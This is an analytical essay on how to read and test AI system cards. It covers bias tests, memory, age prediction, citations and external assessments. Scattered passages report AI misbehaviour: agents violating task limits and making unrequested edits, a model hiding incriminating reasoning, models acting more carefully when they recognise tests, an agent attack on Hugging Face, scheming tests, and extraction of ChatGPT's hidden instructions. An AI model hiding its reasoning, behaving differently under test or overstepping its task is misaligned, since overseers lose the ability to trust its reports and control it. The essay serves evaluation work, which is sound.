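The two companies' tests can therefore give different results for the same model. Suppose a chatbot enthusiastically agrees with two angry users from opposite sides. The answers match, so they could pass Anthropic's test for even-handedness, but OpenAI's would penalise both for amplifying the user's stance. If a model writes a brilliant essay for one side and a competent one for the other, it fails Anthropic's test. It may pass OpenAI's, because neither essay is biased when read alone.

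OpenAI scores political bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The scale is hard to interpret because an average of 0.1 could mean a trace of bias in every answer or serious bias in a few. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero.

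When OpenAI broke down its results by type of prompt, it found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, but moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This result is unflattering to OpenAI's own product, and an overall score like Anthropic's would not have revealed it.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased, and if it were one in 1,000, up to 10% could be. Readers can't calculate this upper limit unless OpenAI publishes the share of responses that are political.

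Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that OpenAI's talk of objectivity doesn't match what its paper contains, and criticises how the paper defines its terms. The criticism has some merit, because two of the five faults concern how the model treats the user, and none directly concerns whether its political claims are true. A model that calmly gave both sides the same false statistic might score well. But the five faults are specific enough for others to apply, unlike a general promise of neutrality.

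OpenAI published these results in a research post, and they cover models from 2024 and 2025. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant has no political evaluation, and its "bias" test is the one about male and female names. Anthropic's cards report political results in the same section as a benchmark on stereotypes about age, race and other characteristics. A reader who searches a card for "bias" should therefore check which kind the developer measured.

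xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's comparison. It is an advantage that xAI didn't produce this score, but the score is only partly independent because the test came from a competitor and used its definition of fairness.

### Slant as users perceive it

Political scientists have also asked users about political slant in language models. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford's business school, and two co-authors. They found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived it when the models discussed contentious topics.

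The most important part of this finding is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-leaning slant, which makes it harder to attribute the perception to Republicans' own politics. But an answer that readers perceive as slanted isn't necessarily wrong. They may see an accurate statement as partisan because one party repeats it more often, and a model that adjusted its facts to avoid that impression would become less reliable.

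Harrison wrote in May 2025, before GPT-5 or either of the Claude models in Anthropic's comparison was released, so the study doesn't contradict their scores. The study also found that many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted, and that more users trust the result. This fits Anthropic's finding that a system prompt can change even-handedness by several points.

Model graders and human raters complement each other. A model grader can compare thousands of pairs of answers that no single user would see together, and people can notice loaded wording that a model trained on similar text rates as neutral. An organisation that serves the whole public, such as a library or a broadcaster, has good reason to want both results. It could show answers to equal numbers of people from each political side, without naming the model, and ask whether they see a slant and in which direction.

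### Other countries and languages

Both companies built their tests around US politics. Anthropic's example pair sets a Democratic view of healthcare against a Republican one, and OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties. OpenAI's early results suggest that its main axes of bias are consistent across regions. This means the same kinds of fault appear elsewhere, but they may not be equally common there, and the models may not be equally fair to every country's parties.

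Paired prompts are harder to write where more than two parties compete. Five parties make ten pairs, so covering one topic with Anthropic's nine types of task would take 90 pairs of prompts, instead of nine for two parties. A tester who reduced the five parties to "left" and "right" could fail to notice that a model treats the two largest parties equally and dismisses the others.

The political centre also differs between countries. A proposal that divides Americans may have broad support in another country, and an answer that presents opinion as evenly split would misinform people there. Local reviewers therefore need to choose the topics and decide which questions are open.

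Answers can also vary by language. A bilingual voter could ask the same question in English and Spanish and get answers that differ in emphasis, which an English-only test would not detect. A tester can easily adapt the paired method to check for this by keeping the political request the same and changing only the language. For a Spanish-language election service in the United States, or any service abroad, a 99% score on Anthropic's test is a reason to try the model, but the service still needs results for its own languages and political parties.

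## Context and traceability features

Anthropic's paired political prompts include no user history. A ChatGPT account may hold years of it, which the model can use when it answers. For example, the model might avoid recommending ibuprofen for a headache to someone who mentioned a pregnancy last month, or leave out the drug's toxic dose when answering someone who wrote about suicide last week.

ChatGPT uses context to personalize the answer in the first case and to protect the user in the second. The two uses have different controls. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even in temporary chats or when Memory or personalization is off. An assessor therefore can't rule out all influence from earlier conversations by turning Memory off.

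Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards which model, context and sources produced an answer. A chatbot can personalize well while keeping almost no record of these, and even a perfect record doesn't mean it used the right facts.

### Safety context

Safety context combines warning signs from several conversations. In a post on zero data retention, OpenAI argues that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. For example, a user might write on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask how to find out when someone leaves work, a question that looks ordinary on its own.

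The GPT-6 Astra card covers the safeguard in a sentence or two, but OpenAI gave a fuller account in its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation is relevant and how long the model should consider it.

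In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI again leaves out the starting rates. It also trained ChatGPT to use the earlier context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI tested Astra with and without safety context on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports significant gains on every set. A gain over an older model could come from better training alone, so readers have to compare Astra's results with and without safety context to see what that context adds.

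OpenAI also checked the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. A factuality average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had only a small flaw (34% scoring 5 and 66% scoring 4) or that more than a fifth had serious errors (78% scoring 5 and 22% scoring 2). A summary could be highly relevant to safety and still attribute to the user a plan that belonged to a character in the user's novel.

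OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the summaries don't spoil ordinary chats, but we can learn little from it about the few people with a mistaken summary, since they would hardly show up in a sample of everyday use.

Three gaps remain in the May post and in the card's passages on safety context:

- **Error rates.** OpenAI doesn't report how often the system writes a summary about someone who poses no risk, or misses someone who does.
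- **Retention.** It keeps summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't give the number of days.
- **Appeal.** It describes no way for a user to read a summary, correct it or contest it.

A user with a false summary might notice only that ChatGPT had become more cautious. The account can also matter because, according to the Astra card, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two assessors who ask the same question from different accounts may therefore get different answers, and neither would be a test error.

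### Age prediction

ChatGPT also estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the person talks about. The estimate can change over time and can put an account in the teen version even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version.

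According to OpenAI's Astra card, the model applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and further safeguards around the model restrict some content and encourage breaks. In tests with these protections in place, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

Those tests begin with the system treating the user as a minor, so they don't measure how many minors get the protections. Sherwood News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI gives no accuracy figure in the January post, on the help page or in the card's passages on teen safeguards.

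An assessor can combine the two kinds of error. Suppose a model handles 95% of difficult prompts safely with teen protections and 75% without them. If 12% of minors don't get the protections, the average for all minors is 92.6%, only slightly below 95%. But the unprotected minors are five times as likely as the others to get an unsafe answer to a difficult prompt.

Adults can also end up in the wrong group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers were put in teen mode. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because most users are probably adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 88 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a rate invented for this example. Teen mode would then include 45 adults, about a third of the accounts in it. To miss fewer minors, a developer would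 usually have to wrongly flag more adults.

Age prediction has a route for correction, but it is described outside the card's safety results. An adult can verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days, and that OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. In January, OpenAI promised that users placed in the wrong age group would "always" have a fast and simple way to do this, but its help page says that availability varies by account. The page also gives an email address for objections, but no figures on how often they succeed or how long they take.

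Anyone testing ChatGPT on health or other sensitive subjects should first check the age category in the account settings. ChatGPT's choice of category depends partly on how long the account has existed, and a new test account has little history.

### Personalization and memory sources

OpenAI introduced memory sources on May 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.5 Instant. When ChatGPT personalizes an answer, this display shows users items ChatGPT used, such as a saved memory or a past chat, and lets them delete or correct those items. It works with all ChatGPT models. OpenAI says custom instructions, files and connected emails can also appear.

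In the announcement, OpenAI warns that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, the list may include only some of the most relevant past chats, not every chat that ChatGPT searched and referenced. A short or empty list therefore doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the answer.

The announcement includes a harmless example of how much an answer can change when the model uses personal context. A user asks which new tea place to try. GPT-5.3 Instant uses little more than the user's city and offers a general list. GPT-5.5 Instant recommends different shops, based on the tea house the user already visits and their preference for Taiwanese teas.

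Remembered details about a user could change advice about health, money or politics in the same way. A user's kidney disease should affect an answer about painkillers, and their credit-card debt should affect one about investing. Using their party membership is harder to justify. It might help with a question about canvassing, but it could also tilt an explanation of a tax proposal towards what the user already believes.

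Personalization can also be based on a false inference. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, an Austrian news article, gives the example of someone who looks up places near a holiday destination, which could lead ChatGPT to assume that the person lives there. If ChatGPT applied that assumption to a question about inheritance tax, it could accurately describe the wrong country's rules.

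ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect as a fixed list. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a June redesign that lets ChatGPT update memories over time. The new system maintains a broader summary instead of the more explicit list of items that the older one kept. OpenAI says the summary can omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user who checks the summary months after an answer may not find the wording that influenced it.

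Users can also easily get deletion wrong. Deleting a chat can leave behind a separate memory saved from it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the original source in place.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card neither describes nor evaluates memory sources, although that feature came out on the same day as the model. In the card's fairness test, OpenAI varies only one personal detail, the user's name. The same design would also work for other details, such as whether the user has diabetes, is in debt or supports a particular party.

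OpenAI came closer to testing accumulated context when it evaluated dots, its always-on agents. In one test, the agent completed an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed along the way. OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. The violations included carrying information between unrelated tasks and making unrequested edits to shared documents, so the rates don't measure misuse of context alone. The increase is still a good reason to test an agent after weeks of use as well as on its first day.

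OpenAI turns the improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Its business associate agreement, the US contract that covers a supplier's handling of patient data, does not cover the feature, and OpenAI tells users not to enter protected health information when using it. A hospital may therefore rule out the feature because of the contract, before considering any test results.

### Four questions about an answer

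If a patient complained that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a blood thinner, an investigator would want to know which model answered, what context the system retrieved, which outside sources the answer cited and what caused the model to give that advice. A display, a citation and a log (a stored record of the full request and response, which a business can keep for its own product) can each answer only some of these questions.

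| Question | Display | Log | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Perhaps the name, but not necessarily the version | Yes, if it includes the exact version | No |
| What context did the system retrieve? | Partly | Yes, if it includes everything sent to the model | No |
| Which outside sources did the answer cite? | Yes, if it shows the links | Yes, and the retrieved text if someone stored it | Yes, but the page may have changed |
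| What caused the answer? | No | No, but it makes a rerun possible | No |

A product name alone doesn't identify the model version that produced an answer, because one name can cover several versions. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether memory influenced a ChatGPT answer, because the display of memory sources is incomplete. OpenAI leaves these sources out of shared chats, so a journalist who receives a link to a shocking answer can't see from it whether an earlier conversation prompted the answer.

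Asking a chatbot what it remembers is a poor substitute for checking a log. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes getting ChatGPT to print the user information in its hidden instructions. The printout had separate sections for saved memories, past topics, recent conversations and other details. The model sometimes invented saved memories using material from the other sections. The system has changed since then, but a language model's printout of this information still needs checking.

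The third and fourth questions can also overlap. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a web search query, for example by adding a user's location when they ask for a restaurant. Personal context can therefore influence which pages the model finds, and a list of links would not explain why the search found those pages and missed others.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its behaviour, so it may not answer the fourth question. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also used another model to judge whether Astra's thoughts about being graded had affected its behaviour, but cautioned that such judgements are "necessarily not causal".

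The better method is to remove one item and rerun the request many times with the same model version and settings. If the advice about the blood thinner changes consistently, the item contributed to it. This requires a log complete enough to recreate the request. The method can also miss a cause that appears twice. If two old chats both mention the patient's kidney disease, removing either one may change nothing, so the investigator has to remove both.

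### Whether a citation supports its claim

A citation can fail to support a claim even when the link works and the claim is true. The page might concern a different drug, year or group of patients. For example, a leaflet on adult doses doesn't support a dose for a child, even if the model got the child's dose right.

The tests of factual accuracy in the GPT-5.5 Instant card don't measure whether links support the claims they accompany, because OpenAI has the grader look only for factual errors. A correct claim with an irrelevant link would pass, while an answer that accurately repeated and cited an outdated government page would fail. OpenAI reported fewer hallucinated claims in medicine, law and finance, but this result doesn't show that the links became more reliable.

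To measure citation support, an assessor splits each answer into separate claims, opens any page cited for each one and marks whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The assessor needs to calculate both the share of cited claims that are fully supported and the share of all claims that are. If an answer makes 20 claims, cites sources for 12 and has full support for nine, the first rate is 75% and the second is 45%. A developer that reported only the first rate could improve it by having the model cite sources for fewer, easier claims.

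A cited source should support the full strength of a claim. In OpenAI's tea example, GPT-5.3 Instant says that tea enthusiasts on Reddit "consistently" mention a particular shop. A link to one enthusiastic thread would show only that somebody likes the shop. This kind of mismatch matters more when a chatbot cites a single small trial for the claim that a supplement "reliably" lowers blood pressure.

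The assessor should also save a copy of each page on the day of the test. Without one, nobody can tell later whether the model misread a page about voter registration or the election office changed the deadline.

### A planted-fact test

An outsider can't see everything ChatGPT retrieves, but can plant a fact and check whether the display shows that it influenced the answer. The test needs two accounts with the same plan, region, age category, custom instructions and memory settings. The plan matters because ChatGPT draws on fewer past chats for free users.

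In one account, the assessor mentions an invented personal fact during an ordinary conversation, such as taking a blood thinner, owing $18,000 on credit cards or volunteering for a political party. In a second account, the assessor has a similar conversation but leaves out the fact. After allowing time for the memory to update, the assessor opens new chats and asks the same questions in both accounts. The questions should include some whose answers the fact ought to affect, such as which painkiller to buy, and some whose answers it ought not to affect, such as how a bill becomes law.

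A temporary chat with personalization turned off is a quicker but weaker comparison. It also removes custom instructions and plugins, so the planted fact may not be the only difference.

Reviewers who don't know which account produced which answer then decide whether the substance changed. For each changed answer, the assessor opens the display and notes whether it includes the planted fact or the chat that contained it. Here is a possible result from 100 questions, using illustrative numbers.

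| Subject of the planted fact | Answers that changed | Display included the fact | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Money | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Politics | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The display caught 28 of the 40 changed answers (70%), but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The political result is based on only ten answers, but it is worth a larger test because people are least likely to notice this kind of influence by themselves. A slightly more favourable account of a party's policy doesn't hint at where it came from the way advice about blood thinners does.

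Some of the 40 changes may be unrelated to the planted fact, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently from the same account. The assessor should therefore ask each question twice in the second account. If the two answers differ in substance for 10 of the 100 questions, about 10 of the 40 changes could also be due to chance, and the display would be right to leave the fact out for those. At best, the display left the fact out for all 10 and showed it for 28 of the 30 real changes, or 93%. Repeating each question several times in both accounts would narrow the range of 70% to 93%.

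Suppose the display also included the planted fact for nine of the 60 unchanged answers. These wouldn't necessarily be mistakes, because ChatGPT may have retrieved the fact and given the same advice anyway. But the fact's appearance in the display would have coincided with a changed answer in only 28 of 37 cases, or 76%, so a user who sees an old chat in the list can't conclude that it altered the advice.

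The assessor can then delete the planted chat, wait and ask again. If the answers still reflect the fact, a saved memory may have survived the deletion, and the settings should show whether one exists. It also helps to mention the same fact in two chats, or put it in a file, because a display that shows one saved memory correctly may miss a detail that ChatGPT pieced together from several places.

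## Testing a card's claims from outside

The planted-fact test needs only two ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Checking some claims in a system card requires less access, and checking others requires far more. An assessor can save time by starting with the easiest check that could prove a claim wrong.

| Access | A claim it can refute | A claim it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The card alone | A length-adjusted score that doesn't follow from the other figures | That the developer ran the test correctly |
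| API and a public test | A HealthBench score for a named version | A score on the developer's private prompts |
| The consumer app | That a crisis banner appears when it should | How often a failure happens across all users |
| Access granted by the developer | How an unreleased model behaves, or one without its filters | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Internal records | That bad responses didn't rise in live use | What users did after they left the chat |

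### Checks that need no permission

A reader can recompute some figures with a calculator. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI gives the unadjusted score, average length and adjusted score for four models on four versions of HealthBench. Each of the 16 sets is internally consistent to within rounding, so a copying mistake is unlikely, though the test run could still have been faulty.

Margins of error can reveal a sample size that the developer left out. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that 99.82% (±0.11) of the model's single replies on claude.ai were harmless when a message suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. If the margin is an ordinary 95% interval and the replies are independent, the number of replies is about:

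n = 1.96² × 0.9982 × 0.0018 ÷ 0.0011² ≈ 5,700

The score would then depend on only about ten failures. The assessor could reasonably ask to read them all, since vague replies would be much less worrying than descriptions of a method.

The next step is to rerun a public test through the API. Anthropic used the public part of MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure, and reports that Sonnet 5 did so in 3.1% of 904 cases, or about 28. An outsider can run the same cases. If they found 60 contradictions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and they would next check whether their model version, settings or grader differed from Anthropic's.

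Anthropic's card also includes results for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so an outsider could run both Claude and OpenAI's models on the same medical questions, with the same grader and length correction. The paired political prompts are public as well.

If an outside rerun of a test produces the same score, it confirms that the developer reported the result accurately. It is weaker evidence of how the model will handle new questions, because the model may have trained on material from a public test. A rerun can also become impossible if the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of one updated test in the Sonnet 5 card because it had withdrawn both models after a US export-control directive.

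Sending new prompts to the consumer app tests the whole product, including its filters and banners. The ChatGPT Health triage study worked this way. But the tester sees only the final result and can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or a wrong guess about the user's age.

Outsiders can't check the private conversations behind much of OpenAI's evidence, such as its hard safety prompts and its claim that mental-health responses got no worse in live use. They can show that the model has a weakness by writing their own prompts, but even a thousand good prompts can't refute a claim about what happened in those conversations.

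Some outside companies repeat such tests across many models. Gray Swan publishes a tracker with 17 indicators, one of which is ideological bias, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The company says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It also works with developers, including OpenAI on the prompt-injection test for Astra and Nvidia on 12 new safety tests. An Nvidia model still did worst in the tracker's prompt-injection results, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks, which is a modest sign that the partnership didn't soften the findings.

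### Testing the 99.82% figure

Suppose an assessor writes 500 messages comparable to those behind Anthropic's 99.82% and sends them to Sonnet 5 on claude.ai. The claimed failure rate is 0.18%, so the assessor should expect about 0.9 failures (500 × 0.0018). The chance of exactly *k* failures is close to:

P(*k*) = e^(−0.9) × 0.9^*k* ÷ *k*!

Adding up these chances shows how surprising each result would be. The table also covers the lower end of Anthropic's margin of error (99.71%) and the 98.80% that Anthropic reports for the same test on the API without a system prompt.

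| Failures in 500 | Chance of at least this many at 99.82% | At 99.71% | At 98.80% (API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 23% | 43% | 98% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 6% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 71% |

If the 99.82% figure were correct, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 400 such tests. That many failures would therefore be strong evidence against the figure, and fairly strong evidence even against the bottom of its margin of error. But five failures would be unsurprising if the assessor had used the API by mistake.

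A test of 500 prompts can show that a claimed failure rate is too low, but finding no failures doesn't confirm the claim. The test would find no failures about 41% of the time if the claimed rate were accurate, and about 8% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, nearly three times the claimed one.

If the assessor's own grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would raise about five false alarms for every 500 harmless replies it graded. At least two people who know the subject should therefore read every flagged reply before the assessor publishes anything.

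Anthropic could still answer that the prompts differed, and it could be right, because two tests with different mixes of prompts can give different results that are both correct for the same model. Suppose, with invented rates, that Sonnet 5 fails 0.1% of straightforward messages and 10% of very subtle ones. It would score 99.82% on Anthropic's set if 0.8% of those messages were subtle, but it would fail about five or six times in 500 on the assessor's set if 10% were.

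To settle the dispute, each side needs to run the other's prompts. Adding more prompts wouldn't be enough, because 5,000 unusually subtle messages would only give a more precise failure rate for unusually subtle messages. Anthropic would give a third party a random sample of its prompts, along with the grading instructions, the exact model version, the system prompt and the reasoning setting. The sample should have at least 2,000 prompts, since even that many should produce only about four failures. Exchanging the prompts privately would also keep them out of future training data.

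| Result of the exchange | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both sides get about 99.82% on Anthropic's prompts and about 99% on the assessor's | The prompts differ in difficulty |
| The assessor finds far more failures than Anthropic on the same prompts, in replies that really are different | The version, system prompt or settings differ |
| The replies are similar but the verdicts aren't | The grading rules differ |

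If the prompts explain the gap between the developer's and the assessor's results, the more useful result is the one whose prompts better represent the people who will use the product. A counselling service might reasonably prefer the assessor's harder prompts. The developer's number would still be accurate, but a poor basis for that service's decision.

### Outside testers named in the cards

Developers also invite outsiders to test a model before release, and report the results in the card. This gives readers evidence about versions and configurations they can't access themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Sonnet 5 tests in-house, but its Transparency Hub lists several outside organisations that have tested its models. They include METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

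Most external tests that cards describe concern catastrophic risks. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI lists work by the UK's AI Security Institute under cybersecurity safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the testing company looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about automated AI research. None of these tests measured whether a model gives sound medical or financial advice.

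OpenAI consults clinicians about health and mental health, but helping to design a product is different from testing it for faults. A phrase such as "we worked with outside experts" could describe either.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about the terms that outside testers accept and includes excerpts from their contracts. It describes three kinds of work. Some testers apply their own methods to a model, some review OpenAI's methods, and some try the model on tasks from their own specialty and fill in surveys. The first kind gives the most independent evidence because the tester decides what to try. A reviewer of OpenAI's methods may find a flaw in an experiment but doesn't produce a separate result.

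An assessor can put five questions to any external test.

The developer usually chooses the tester. It can choose well, but it can also avoid a group known for harsh findings, and readers won't know which groups it didn't invite.

How much an outside tester can check depends partly on how long they have. A week may be enough time to run a prepared benchmark but not to investigate a surprising result. A company's own staff can also run short of time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to complete tests properly.

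Outside testers don't always get the version of a model that customers use. OpenAI gives them early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and sometimes models with fewer safeguards. Testing these can reveal abilities that filters would hide. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz writes that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model that was stronger at AI research than the one released. METR's result was therefore informative about the technology but couldn't be applied directly to the product.

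OpenAI offers to compensate all its testers with money or model credits, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

Under one of the published excerpts, testers must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The output of an unreleased model counts as confidential, as does work the tester creates with it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a review. Under another excerpt, researchers can publish noncommercial findings without approval if the findings come from a version already available to the public.

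The last question matters most to a reader deciding what to infer from a lack of bad news. If four testers worked on a model and only two published reports, the other two may have found nothing interesting, or OpenAI may have withheld approval. A developer could remove most of that doubt by listing every external test it commissioned, whether or not a report followed.

### Assessors inside the company

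In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring records, and may talk with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

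Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access. It points out on its blog that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A tester who sees only the finished model can't examine how it came to behave as it does.

The arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same report, OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Slack matters because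 an employee may mention a failed test to a colleague there without recording it in a formal document.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, describes the terms of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI. A team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a removal affects its conclusions.

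A stricter rule covers what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that. A declined attestation is therefore a finding about the limits of the assessment, but it doesn't prove that the employee was right.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors credible, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for two outside evaluators, similarly distinguishes auditors who have an employee's access from people hired for a specific job.

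For health, finance and politics, the assessments' narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the rules on access. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR, for instance, will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. None of the four published assignments involves checking the claim that mental-health responses got no worse in live use, or splitting the High Stakes result into medicine, law and finance.

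Someone with internal access could settle both questions fairly quickly. For the mental-health claim, they could look up the counts missing from the cards and have clinicians reread a sample of the conversations. They could work with de-identified conversations in a secure room and publish only the counts, so users' privacy wouldn't have to prevent the check.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes tests by both developers and outsiders less reliable. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will score better than its ordinary behaviour warrants.

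In an automated audit by Anthropic, Sonnet 5 voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 6% of transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic also compared audit transcripts with real ones using two methods, one based on the model's internal activity and the other on its own ratings of realism. Entirely invented, conversation-only scenarios were the easiest to tell apart from real use with both methods.

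The two methods gave different results on more realistic scenarios. The model's ratings distinguished scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, but the measure of internal activity didn't. The ratings failed to distinguish invented scenarios from real sessions when the invented ones ran in a real coding environment. All the real sessions in this comparison were internal coding work, so the results can't show how easily Sonnet 5 would recognise a test about medicine or elections.

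Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour when models recognise that they are being tested, but the trend is unhelpful. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test messages as tests and fails on 0.1% of those, but fails on 2% of the messages it takes for real. The measured failure rate will be 0.48%. If the model takes nearly all ordinary users' messages for real, those users will face a failure rate of about 2%, roughly four times the measured rate.

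If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that usually casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure, because a model that gives dangerous advice when it suspects a test may well give it when it doesn't. But a failure can also mislead. For example, a model might treat an obviously artificial scene as fiction and play along with a request it would refuse from a real person.

Independent assessors face the same problem, because a tidy case description that asks for a single-letter answer looks like an exam whoever sends it. An assessor can write each case in two forms, one tidy and one with the spelling mistakes, missing details and changes of subject that real users produce. If the model's scores on the two forms differ widely, the tidy score is a poor guide to real use. The difference doesn't prove that the model recognised a test, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that format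 alone can change triage results.

### What AI safety laws require

Developers publish most of what is in a system card by choice. Several recent laws require some disclosure, but they mainly concern disasters.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information about the models to businesses that build on them. For the most powerful models, companies must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its safety chapter singles out four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of the resulting paperwork goes to regulators and business customers, so the public may never see it.

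California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. The report, which can be part of the system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A misleading score for advice on medicines would normally fall outside that ban, even if the advice harmed many people in separate incidents.

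Anthropic's compliance framework reflects this focus. It applies to both SB 53 and the EU code, and covers the same four kinds of risk as the code's safety chapter. Of these, harmful manipulation is the closest to what everyday political tests cover. It might include a large covert influence campaign, but is unlikely to include a chatbot that writes a better essay for one party than for the other.

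New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It applies to severe harms, so a single bad answer about a tax deadline isn't the kind of incident developers would have to report.

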